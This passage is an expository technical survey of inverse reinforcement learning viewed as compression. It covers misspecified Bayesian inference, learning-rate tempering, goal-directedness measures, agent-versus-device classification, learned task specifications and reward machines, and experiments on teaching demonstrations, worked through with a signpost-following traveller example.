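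The failure requires an endless list of rewards and a code with short codewords for the marks. If each mark's codeword were twice as long, a lucky mark would take 1.4 bits per junction and the signpost reward would win. With a finite list, the posterior eventually concentrates on the reward whose predictions are closest to the truth. The Bayesian average also has a limited error rate. Whenever it predicts the wrong turn, it has given the actual turn a probability of at most one half, so encoding that turn takes at least one bit. Its total code length can't be much more than the best reward's, so if the best reward is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the average is wrong at most 28.6 per cent of the time in the long run.

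Grünwald and Langford give a criterion that avoids the failure. It adds the observed error rate to

√[ (ln(1/P) + ln n) / 2n ],

where P is the hypothesis's prior probability. For a long record, the signpost reward scores about 0.20 and a lucky mark about 0.49, so the lower score goes to the right reward. This criterion is a bound on future errors and no longer corresponds to a code length.

### Giving the evidence less weight

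A learner choosing from a finite list can also be misled for a long time. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested standard Bayesian linear regression on simulated data. The outcome depended on four inputs, and the candidate models used up to 50 inputs in one setting and up to 100 in another. When the noise was the same everywhere, as the models assumed, the standard method worked very well. They then set about half the data points to exactly zero, with no noise, and doubled the noise variance in the rest. The four-input model was still the best, but standard Bayesian regression preferred models that were far too complex. It recovered only with very large samples, and needed more data with 100 inputs than with 50.

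The cause is called hypercompression. A Bayesian average of many poor models can encode the data more briefly than the best single model, because the average isn't itself one of the models. The shorter code is no problem for a learner who only wants to compress behaviour, but it misleads one who wants to know which reward best explains that behaviour.

Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

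P_η(R | D) ∝ P(R) P(D | R)^η.

In bits, the learner minimises L(R) + η L(D | R), so at η = 0.5 each extra bit used to describe the reward must save two bits on the behaviour. If we apply η to the traveller's NML lengths from the previous section, the signpost reward has the lower total when η is above 0.57, and the constant reward does when η is below that. After ten such journeys, the threshold is about 0.05. On the road with endless marks, even η = 0.96 is enough to give the signpost reward the lower total. For η below 1, the weighted total is a criterion for choosing rewards and not the length of a real code, because P(D | R)^η sums to more than one over all possible data.

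The obvious Bayesian method for choosing η picks the value whose averaged predictions give the shortest code, but it tends to choose values close to 1 and doesn't help. For each η on a grid, Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm instead goes through the data in order and computes the posterior from the items seen so far. It then finds the expected code length of the next item when coded with a single hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior. The algorithm chooses the η with the smallest total. This expected length is never shorter than the length under the averaged prediction, and it is much longer when the posterior is spread over hypotheses that disagree. SafeBayes therefore lowers η when the code is short because of the averaging.

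In the regression experiments, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes when the model was right and far better when it was wrong. In one run with 100 data points, it chose an η of about 0.4. Grünwald had earlier proved that the method finds the best available distribution if the likelihood ratios between hypotheses are bounded and the learner averages its successive posteriors. Boltzmann models have bounded likelihood ratios if they have finitely many actions, bounded rewards and bounded β, but the theorem also assumes independent observations. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) covers other proposed ways to set η.

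### A learning rate is not a lower β

Both η and β control how strongly behaviour counts as evidence, and it is tempting to treat them as one number. The partition function makes them different. Raising the likelihood to the power η multiplies the saving by η, while replacing β with ηβ also changes Z. In natural units, the two savings are

η[ βJ − ln Z(β) ] and ηβJ − ln Z(ηβ).

Since ln Z is convex in β and zero at β = 0, the first saving never exceeds the second when η is between 0 and 1. The table gives new calculations for the traveller's route, starting from β = 5 and using η = 0.5. The savings are in bits and exclude those needed to state the reward.

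| Reward | β = 5 | Likelihood to the power 0.5 | β = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signpost | 5.38 | 2.69 | 10.51 |
| Exact route | 7.21 | 3.61 | 3.61 |

Halving β improves the signpost model, because β = 5 fits a more careful traveller than this one, who ignored two signs. Halving η can't improve any model. It shrinks both savings equally, so the exact-route reward keeps its lead, whereas halving β puts the signpost reward ahead. For the exact-route reward, the two changes are practically the same because its Z stays close to 1. Lowering β is the right correction when the agent is noisier than the model's β implies, and lowering η is right when the form of the model is wrong. If β is already a free parameter, rescaling it has no effect, but changing η still does.

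Grünwald and van Ommen note a similar difference in regression, where η and the inverse noise variance are interchangeable in the exponent but not in the normalising factor.

Topper and colleagues adjusted β and the power on the likelihood separately. They found that a low β made some incorrect reward machines look more plausible than the true one. A high β made the likelihood so extreme that the prior hardly mattered and the search got stuck. They therefore set β to 50 and raised the likelihood to the power 1/T. T was 200, 300 and 50 in their three tasks, so demonstrations of 25,000, 10,000 and 30,000 steps had about as much weight as 125, 33 and 600 steps. They chose T to make the search work rather than to correct for a wrong model, but the formula is the same in both cases.

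### Which errors IRL can tolerate

Real agents are unlikely to fit any simple model exactly, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives necessary and sufficient conditions on how far a demonstrator may depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes misleading. It treats wrong parameter values and small policy perturbations separately. Two simple calculations show why the type of error matters.

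A wrong β can be harmless because the likelihood depends only on the product of β and the reward. If the traveller's β is 2 and the learner assumes it is 1, the learner can fit the behaviour by doubling the reward, and the doubled reward still ranks all policies correctly. This works only if the learner's list of candidate rewards contains the rescaled ones.

A wrong discount factor is more serious. Suppose an agent gives up one point now for a prize worth two points two steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the prize is worth 1.62 points at the time of the choice, so waiting makes sense. A learner who assumes a discount factor of 0.5 must conclude that the prize is worth more than four points. If the agent later chooses between the prize and three points, both available immediately, the learner will recommend the prize, but the agent would rather have the three points. More observations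 of the first choice can't correct this.

The learner can also be wrong about which options the agent had. Suppose roadworks had closed the signposted road at the two junctions where the traveller ignored the sign. The traveller then made no mistakes, and a learner that didn't know about the roadworks would underestimate β. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that such errors can be catastrophic.

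Inferring the model of behaviour along with the reward, and counting the bits for both, doesn't guarantee that the learner avoids these errors. The same paper reports a negative result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who showed that a learner that prefers jointly simple pairs of planner and reward always has degenerate solutions available. Any planner and reward that together produce a policy π give a description of π, so their joint length is at least K(π) minus a constant. A planner that ignores rewards and contains π, paired with a reward of zero, takes only about K(π) bits. The agent's real planner and reward can therefore be shorter than this degenerate pair by at most a constant, however long the learner watches.

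## Experiments that infer goals from predictive gain

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compute something very close to the Boltzmann saving for agents in small simulated worlds. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the amount by which the best Boltzmann model for a goal U predicts a policy π better than uniformly random actions do:

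MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t | s_t) − log(1/k) ) ].

Here k is the number of available actions and π_β is the soft policy for U with rationality parameter β. MEG is therefore the saving at the best β, averaged over everything the policy might do rather than calculated for one record. A traveller who follows each sign with probability 0.9 scores 10.62 bits. Since β may be negative, a traveller who ignores each sign with probability 0.9 also scores 10.62 bits. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistently working against a goal is also unlikely to be an accident.

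In the first example, a mouse that moves towards a piece of cheese with probability 0.8 scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores one bit, the maximum for a single choice between two directions.

They also prove that if an agent can affect a final outcome only through some intermediate states, its score for the best goal defined on those states is at least as high as its score for the best goal defined on the outcome. An observer can therefore find evidence of goal-directedness without looking far into the future. But a high score doesn't show whether the agent wants the intermediate states for their own sake.

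### Known and unknown goals in CliffWorld

The experiments use CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner without stepping onto a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind carries it one square further up than it intended. It gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal from one square to as many as four and computed an optimal policy for each version. They scored each policy twice, first with the true reward and then with the highest-scoring reward a small neural network could find. The table converts their results to bits, assuming they used natural logarithms, as they did for the mouse.

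| Squares in the goal | Score under the true reward | Score under the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5 | 49.5 |
| 2 | 30.9 | 46.3 |
| 3 | 24.2 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 51.1 |

They conclude that a policy scores lower under the true reward when the task is easier, because more policies do well. This is broadly right, although the score rises slightly when the goal grows from three squares to four. A wider goal tends to lower the score because more actions tie for best. For an optimal policy the best β is infinite, and predicting a choice among k actions, m of them tied for best, then saves log₂(k/m) bits. The tested policy consistently heads for the nearest goal squares, so a reward for only those squares breaks the ties and predicts the policy better.

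Choosing the narrower reward is a mistake if the learner wants the agent's actual reward. With four goal squares, the narrower reward scores about 24 bits per episode better than the true one, and more episodes would widen the gap. The agent had no preference among its optimal actions, but it broke ties consistently, which looks like a preference.

In the first row, a network that can represent the true reward should score at least 54.5 bits, but the average over several runs was only 49.5. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their search may stop at a local maximum, so its results are lower bounds.

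Another experiment tested ε-greedy agents, which pick a random action a fraction ε of the time and otherwise take the best action. At ε = 0.1, the score under the true reward was 3.5 bits, compared with 54.5 bits for the optimal policy. The best reward found still scored 37.7 bits. By ε = 0.9, both scores had fallen almost to zero.

A few random actions probably do so much damage because a Boltzmann agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while an ε-greedy agent makes both equally often. The same thing can happen at the junctions. Suppose ten of the signs are worth one point each and the other ten are worth ten points each, and the traveller ignores one sign of each kind. With one β for all 20 junctions, the largest saving is 6.6 bits, compared with 10.6 when all the signs are worth the same. A learner who is free to choose the reward can recover the difference by falsely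 valuing all the signs equally, so a wrong model of mistakes can distort the inferred reward. The network may have done something similar in CliffWorld, where stepping onto the cliff carries a large penalty.

Neither experiment counts the bits needed to state the reward. Stating a reward for each of the 40 squares, at two bits per square, would take 80 bits. The sender states the reward only once, so a saving of 51.1 bits per episode would cover this in two episodes. At ε = 0.9, the best reward found saves 0.13 bits per episode, so covering the 80 bits would take about 600 episodes. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalizing complex utility functions as one way to stop a contrived reward from fitting any policy, but they instead define rewards only on variables that exclude the agent's own actions.

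The score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some reward on its own actions, so the paper suggests that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would be uninformative. If the observer leaves out the variable that the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. Computing the score also requires running other policies in the same environment. The paper does not test the method outside small grids.

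### Agents and devices

MEG compares a goal with random behaviour, which is a weak baseline. A wheel turning at a constant speed is far from random, but few people would say it has a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goals with mechanical rules instead. It defines a device as a rule that maps a system's past observations and actions to its next action, and an agent as a goal together with a planner that pursues it approximately.

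They give half the prior probability to devices and half to agents, so naming the kind of system takes one bit. In the general theory, a device whose program is ℓ bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ), and they suggest the same kind of weighting for utility functions. Encoding the system's behaviour with the Bayesian average over all devices then takes at most ℓ bits more than encoding it with the best device, where ℓ is the length of that device's program. The posterior probability of "agent" therefore depends on the difference in length between two mixture codes, one for devices and one for agents.

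The theory has the same limitation as Kosoy's simplicity-weighted score. By the planner inequality, describing an agent as a device takes only a constant number of extra bits. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for computing time, but then agents have an unfair advantage because their planning isn't penalized, and almost anything may look like an agent. To compensate, they propose counting each bit in a goal's description as two bits. They didn't test either proposal.

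The experiments use much simpler priors. A triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's actions depend only on what is in front of it and its last action, which gives 24 situations. The code for devices starts by giving the four actions equal probability in each situation and updates those probabilities as the triangle acts. The first action in a new situation takes 2 bits, repeating it the next time that situation occurs takes 1.32 bits, and repeating it once more takes 1 bit. The code for agents gives equal weight to the four balloons, so naming the goal takes 2 bits, and it averages over all error rates.

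The experimenter chose the triangle's movements. This table lists the reported code lengths, converted to bits, and also the code length under uniformly random actions where the paper gives the number of steps.

| Behaviour | Random actions | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 50.0 | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | – | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | – | 26.2 | 16.3 |
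| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 132.0 | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Changes its goal on the way | – | 93.0 | 132.9 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 200.0 | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The first four results agree with most people's intuitions, including the one for the triangle that took a very indirect route. (For the wall follower, the posterior probability in the paper doesn't match the two code lengths, but the device wins on either figure.)

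The triangle that changed its goal looks like a device only because the agent code in the table allows one goal per journey. Orseau and colleagues also tried an agent code in which the goal can change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). This code describes the journey in 43.7 bits, less than half the length of the device code, so a slightly too rigid model of the agent was enough to change the classification.

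When the triangle moved at random, the method gave "device" a probability of 92 per cent, although neither description was shorter than the 200 bits needed to send the actions literally. The method compared only two hypotheses, and the device description was the shorter one. Including the random baseline as a third hypothesis would have avoided this.

We can apply their method to the traveller, who ignored two of 20 signs. With following signs as the only possible goal, averaging over error rates gives

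log₂(21 × 190) = 11.96 bits,

exactly the length of the code that states the number of followed signs and then which ones. A device would learn separately what to do at left-pointing and right-pointing signs. If there are 12 and 8 of these, and the traveller ignored one of each, the device code takes 13.46 bits. The traveller is then an agent with probability 74 per cent. If the goal must be named from a list of four, the agent code grows to 13.96 bits and the probability falls to 41 per cent. This resembles Dennett's example of the thermostat, which Orseau and colleagues describe as being on a knife edge, because "keep the room at this temperature" and "turn on the heating when it is colder than this" are about equally simple.

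The experiments use only four possible goals, so they can't show how well length-based priors would distinguish among many. Orseau and colleagues also leave open how closely the method matches human judgements.

### Pass/fail goals and chance success

Some tasks depend on the order of events. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that must reach a yellow charging tile without touching red lava tiles. If it steps on a blue water tile, it must also dry off on a brown tile before charging. A reward that depends only on the current tile can't express the drying rule, because the robot has to remember whether it is wet.

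Their hypotheses are pass/fail rules about whole journeys. Let s be the fraction of demonstrations that satisfy a rule and q the probability that random actions would satisfy it. The saving per demonstration is

s log₂(s/q) + (1 − s) log₂[(1 − s)/(1 − q)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin with the demonstrator's success rate and a coin with the chance success rate. A rule's posterior probability is proportional to 2 raised to the product of this saving and the number of demonstrations, provided that s is at least q. Without that condition, which corresponds to requiring β ≥ 0, a rule and its opposite would always have the same score.

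The formula gives the Boltzmann saving for a pass/fail goal, with β fitted to the success rate. Because the goal need not be met every time, this model can describe some records much better than the satisficing model did. For the traveller who followed 18 signs on each of nine journeys and only 10 on a tenth, the satisficing model saved 7.7 bits and a Boltzmann model with one β saved 83.2. The rule "follow at least 18 signs", with a success rate of nine in ten, saves 105.8 bits. These figures exclude the bits needed to specify parameters chosen after seeing the journeys.

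If every demonstration satisfies a rule, the rule scores log₂(1/q) bits per demonstration, so among such rules the one least likely to be satisfied by chance scores highest. For the single journey on which the traveller followed 18 signs, the best rule of the form "follow at least m signs" has m = 18 and scores 12.28 bits, the same as the fraction score.

This preference for narrow rules lets Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues search efficiently. If one rule implies another and both accept the same demonstrations, the broader rule can't score higher, so they don't need to compute its chance success rate. But the same preference would favour a rule that accepts only the demonstrated journeys. The score doesn't penalise a rule's length, so the list of candidates has to exclude such rules.

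In the experiment, the robot started with two rules, to reach a charging tile and to avoid lava. A human operator gave five demonstrations, and a small grammar generated 930 candidates for the missing rule. The program found the right one, that the robot must not charge while wet, in about 95 seconds. It computed chance success rates for 172 of the candidates, or about 18 per cent.

If the 930 candidate rules are equally likely, naming one takes log₂ 930, or 9.9 bits. Five successful demonstrations save more bits than this if random actions would satisfy the rule less than about 25 per cent of the time. The 9.9 bits don't affect the ranking, however, because every rule takes the same number. A prior based on formula length might have changed the ranking, but the experiment doesn't test one.

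The paper also shows why a rule may transfer better than a numerical reward. The researchers used maximum-entropy IRL to learn a reward for reaching a charging tile and avoiding lava. In the original grid, an agent that maximised this reward avoided the lava. When they removed one charging tile, the same reward led the agent through the lava. The rule "never touch lava" still applies in the changed grid. This is a single constructed example, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

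Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia later replaced maximum entropy with maximum causal entropy to handle environments that involve chance. In their example, an agent tries to reach a yellow tile but fails because the wind blows it off course. If this is the only demonstration, the success rate is zero, and the earlier formula would rule out the true goal. With a code for actions that has a positive β, the agent's attempts to move towards the tile can still count as evidence. They also add a prior over rules, which makes their method a two-part code if the prior is based on the lengths of the rules.

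For a rule about the order of events, the state has to include everything that has happened so far, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the journey. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia avoid this by merging histories whose differences no longer matter. They prove that the resulting binary decision diagram, a compressed decision tree, grows only linearly with the length of the journey.

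### Reward machines

Reward machines can also express tasks that involve memory, and they aren't limited to pass/fail rewards. A table gives the next state and the reward for each combination of the machine's internal state and an observed label, such as "coffee" or "office". Since the table has a definite size, reward machines are natural candidates for selection by description length.

Topper and colleagues give each entry in the table a prior probability of 3/4 that the reward is zero and 3/5 that the machine stays in the same state. Encoding a zero reward therefore takes 0.42 bits, and encoding a stay in the same state takes 0.74 bits. In a machine with three states, a move to a particular other state takes 2.32 bits. If the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, a reward of 1 takes 2 bits. The prior therefore favours machines that rarely change state or give nonzero rewards.

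It would also penalise larger machines, because every additional state adds a row to the table, and with five labels each new row would take at least 5.8 bits. Topper and colleagues raise the likelihood, but not the prior, to the power 1/T, so each bit in the table counts as much as T bits of behaviour. With T at 200, a new row would have to shorten the description of the behaviour by at least 1,150 bits.

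Topper and colleagues didn't make this comparison in their experiments. They fixed the number of states at its true value, three in two tasks and four in the third, and excluded machines with unreachable states, so the search couldn't return a larger machine or one with an unused state. They would prefer to infer the number of states too, and suggest a sampling method that can move between machines of different sizes.

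The three tasks take place in gridworlds. In the first, which comes from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, the agent has to recharge without being wet. In the second, it delivers coffee to an office without bumping into decorations. The third is the same as the second, except that one coffee machine makes strong coffee, worth two points at the office, and the other makes weak coffee, worth one. For each task, Topper and colleagues ran the search three times and kept the reward machine with the highest score. They then trained an agent on that reward machine and measured how much of the true reward the agent earned.

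| Task | Average reward of the expert | Average reward of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Recharging | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One kind of coffee | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Two kinds of coffee | 1.37 | 2.00 |

The agent could beat the expert because Topper and colleagues deliberately made the expert noisy. In the third task, the agent earned the full two points for strong coffee every time, so the inferred machine captured enough of the task to produce good behaviour. But they tested the agent only in the gridworld where the expert gave its demonstrations, and a different reward with the same optimal policy there would have done just as well. They could have tested whether the machine had the right reward by moving the coffee machines or the office.

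They also didn't compare their method's accuracy with that of the method for pass/fail rules. That method requires checking, for every pair of candidates, whether one implies the other. With millions of machines there are trillions of pairs, which they estimate would take weeks or months to check.

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2021) looks for probable finite automata, which are pass/fail counterparts of reward machines. It combines a maximum-entropy planner with an existing algorithm that learns automata from labelled examples, so it can search sets of automata far too large to enumerate. The automata still use a small number of conditions defined in advance, such as the colour of a tile. A complete description length would also include the bits needed to define those conditions.

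### Choosing which behaviour to observe

The studies above take the demonstrations as given, but a learner may be able to request particular ones. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose where the expert starts. The learner picks the starting state with the largest expected information gain, the average of

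log P(τ | R) − log P(τ | data so far)

over rewards R drawn from its current posterior and trajectories τ that an expert with reward R would produce. This is a predictive gain too, but the baseline is the learner's own average prediction. Random actions can be a poor baseline for this purpose, because a trajectory that all the remaining rewards predict equally well has a large saving and teaches the learner nothing.

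One of the gridworlds contains a jail that no agent can leave. All actions there are equally useless, so the expert acts completely at random. An earlier method, which requests demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict, requested only ones that started in the jail. Choosing demonstrations by information gain avoids this, because the expert would act the same way in the jail under any reward. In two kinds of gridworld, this approach left the learner less uncertain about the reward and produced better policies than random selection and the other baselines did. The experts were simulated with the same Boltzmann model that the learner assumed, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with people.

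### Demonstrations meant to teach

People who know that someone is learning from them may choose informative behaviour without being told to. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments from 2016 on how doing a task differs from showing someone how to do it.

In their model, a person who is simply doing a task follows the Boltzmann likelihood. An observer who assumes this arrives at a posterior P(R | j) after seeing trajectory j. A teacher anticipates that inference and chooses trajectories with probability

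P_show(j | R) ∝ P(R | j)^α.

The parameter α controls how strongly the teacher prefers informative trajectories. Written as exp(α ln P(R | j)), the formula is another Boltzmann likelihood, with the logarithm of the observer's posterior as the teacher's "return" and α in place of β. In coding terms, the teacher prefers trajectories after which the observer would need few bits to encode the right reward.

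The first experiment used a grid with three possible goals and 60 online participants, one of whom Ho and colleagues excluded for missing data. The "doing" group earned a bonus for reaching the goal, while the "showing" group's bonus depended on how well a partner did after watching them. For two of the goals, one direct route made the destination clear early on, while another could also have led to a different goal. Over three trials per goal, the showing group took the clearer route 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 for the doing group. For the third goal, the showing group more often took a swerving path, which the model hadn't predicted.

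In the second experiment, another 60 people (58 after exclusions) crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost them two points. People only doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it went out of their way to walk on safe colours and often stepped back and forth between them. The showing group revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the doing group, but earned about the same number of points.

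A learner that assumes people are only doing the task will treat these detours as mistakes. If its code gives the efficient step a probability of 0.9, each deliberate detour at a choice between two directions takes 3.32 bits instead of 0.15. The ordinary Boltzmann model can fit such detours by lowering β, which makes people look more careless when they are trying harder to be understood. For people who were doing the task, the best β was 50 for seven of the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours. For people who were showing it, the best β was lower in four of the eight, and in one case it fell from 50 to about 3.

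Teaching can also have the opposite effect and make the fitted β too high. If the traveller wants to show someone that they follow signposts, the most informative route follows all 20. A learner that fits β to this lesson sets it to infinity, and then needs infinitely many bits to encode the first sign that the traveller ignores on an ordinary journey.

Ho and colleagues gave both kinds of demonstration to a standard maximum-likelihood IRL algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task. Although that assumption is wrong for showing, the algorithm recovered the true rewards better from showing than from doing. A teacher's detours take more bits to encode, but they also reveal which colours are safe, and in this experiment that information outweighed the extra bits.

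That result may depend on a restriction in the test, which let the algorithm assign a positive reward only to the goal tile. Without this restriction, the algorithm might have inferred that someone who kept stepping back and forth between orange and purple tiles liked being on them. That inference would shorten the code for the behaviour but make the reward estimate worse.

One possible remedy is to state in one bit whether the demonstrator is teaching, then use the matching code. The teaching model fitted the showing group better than the ordinary model did, and the reverse held for the doing group, so the two kinds of behaviour can be told apart, at least on average. But the researchers already knew which group each person was in. They leave to future work whether a learner that recognises teaching could learn more from it.
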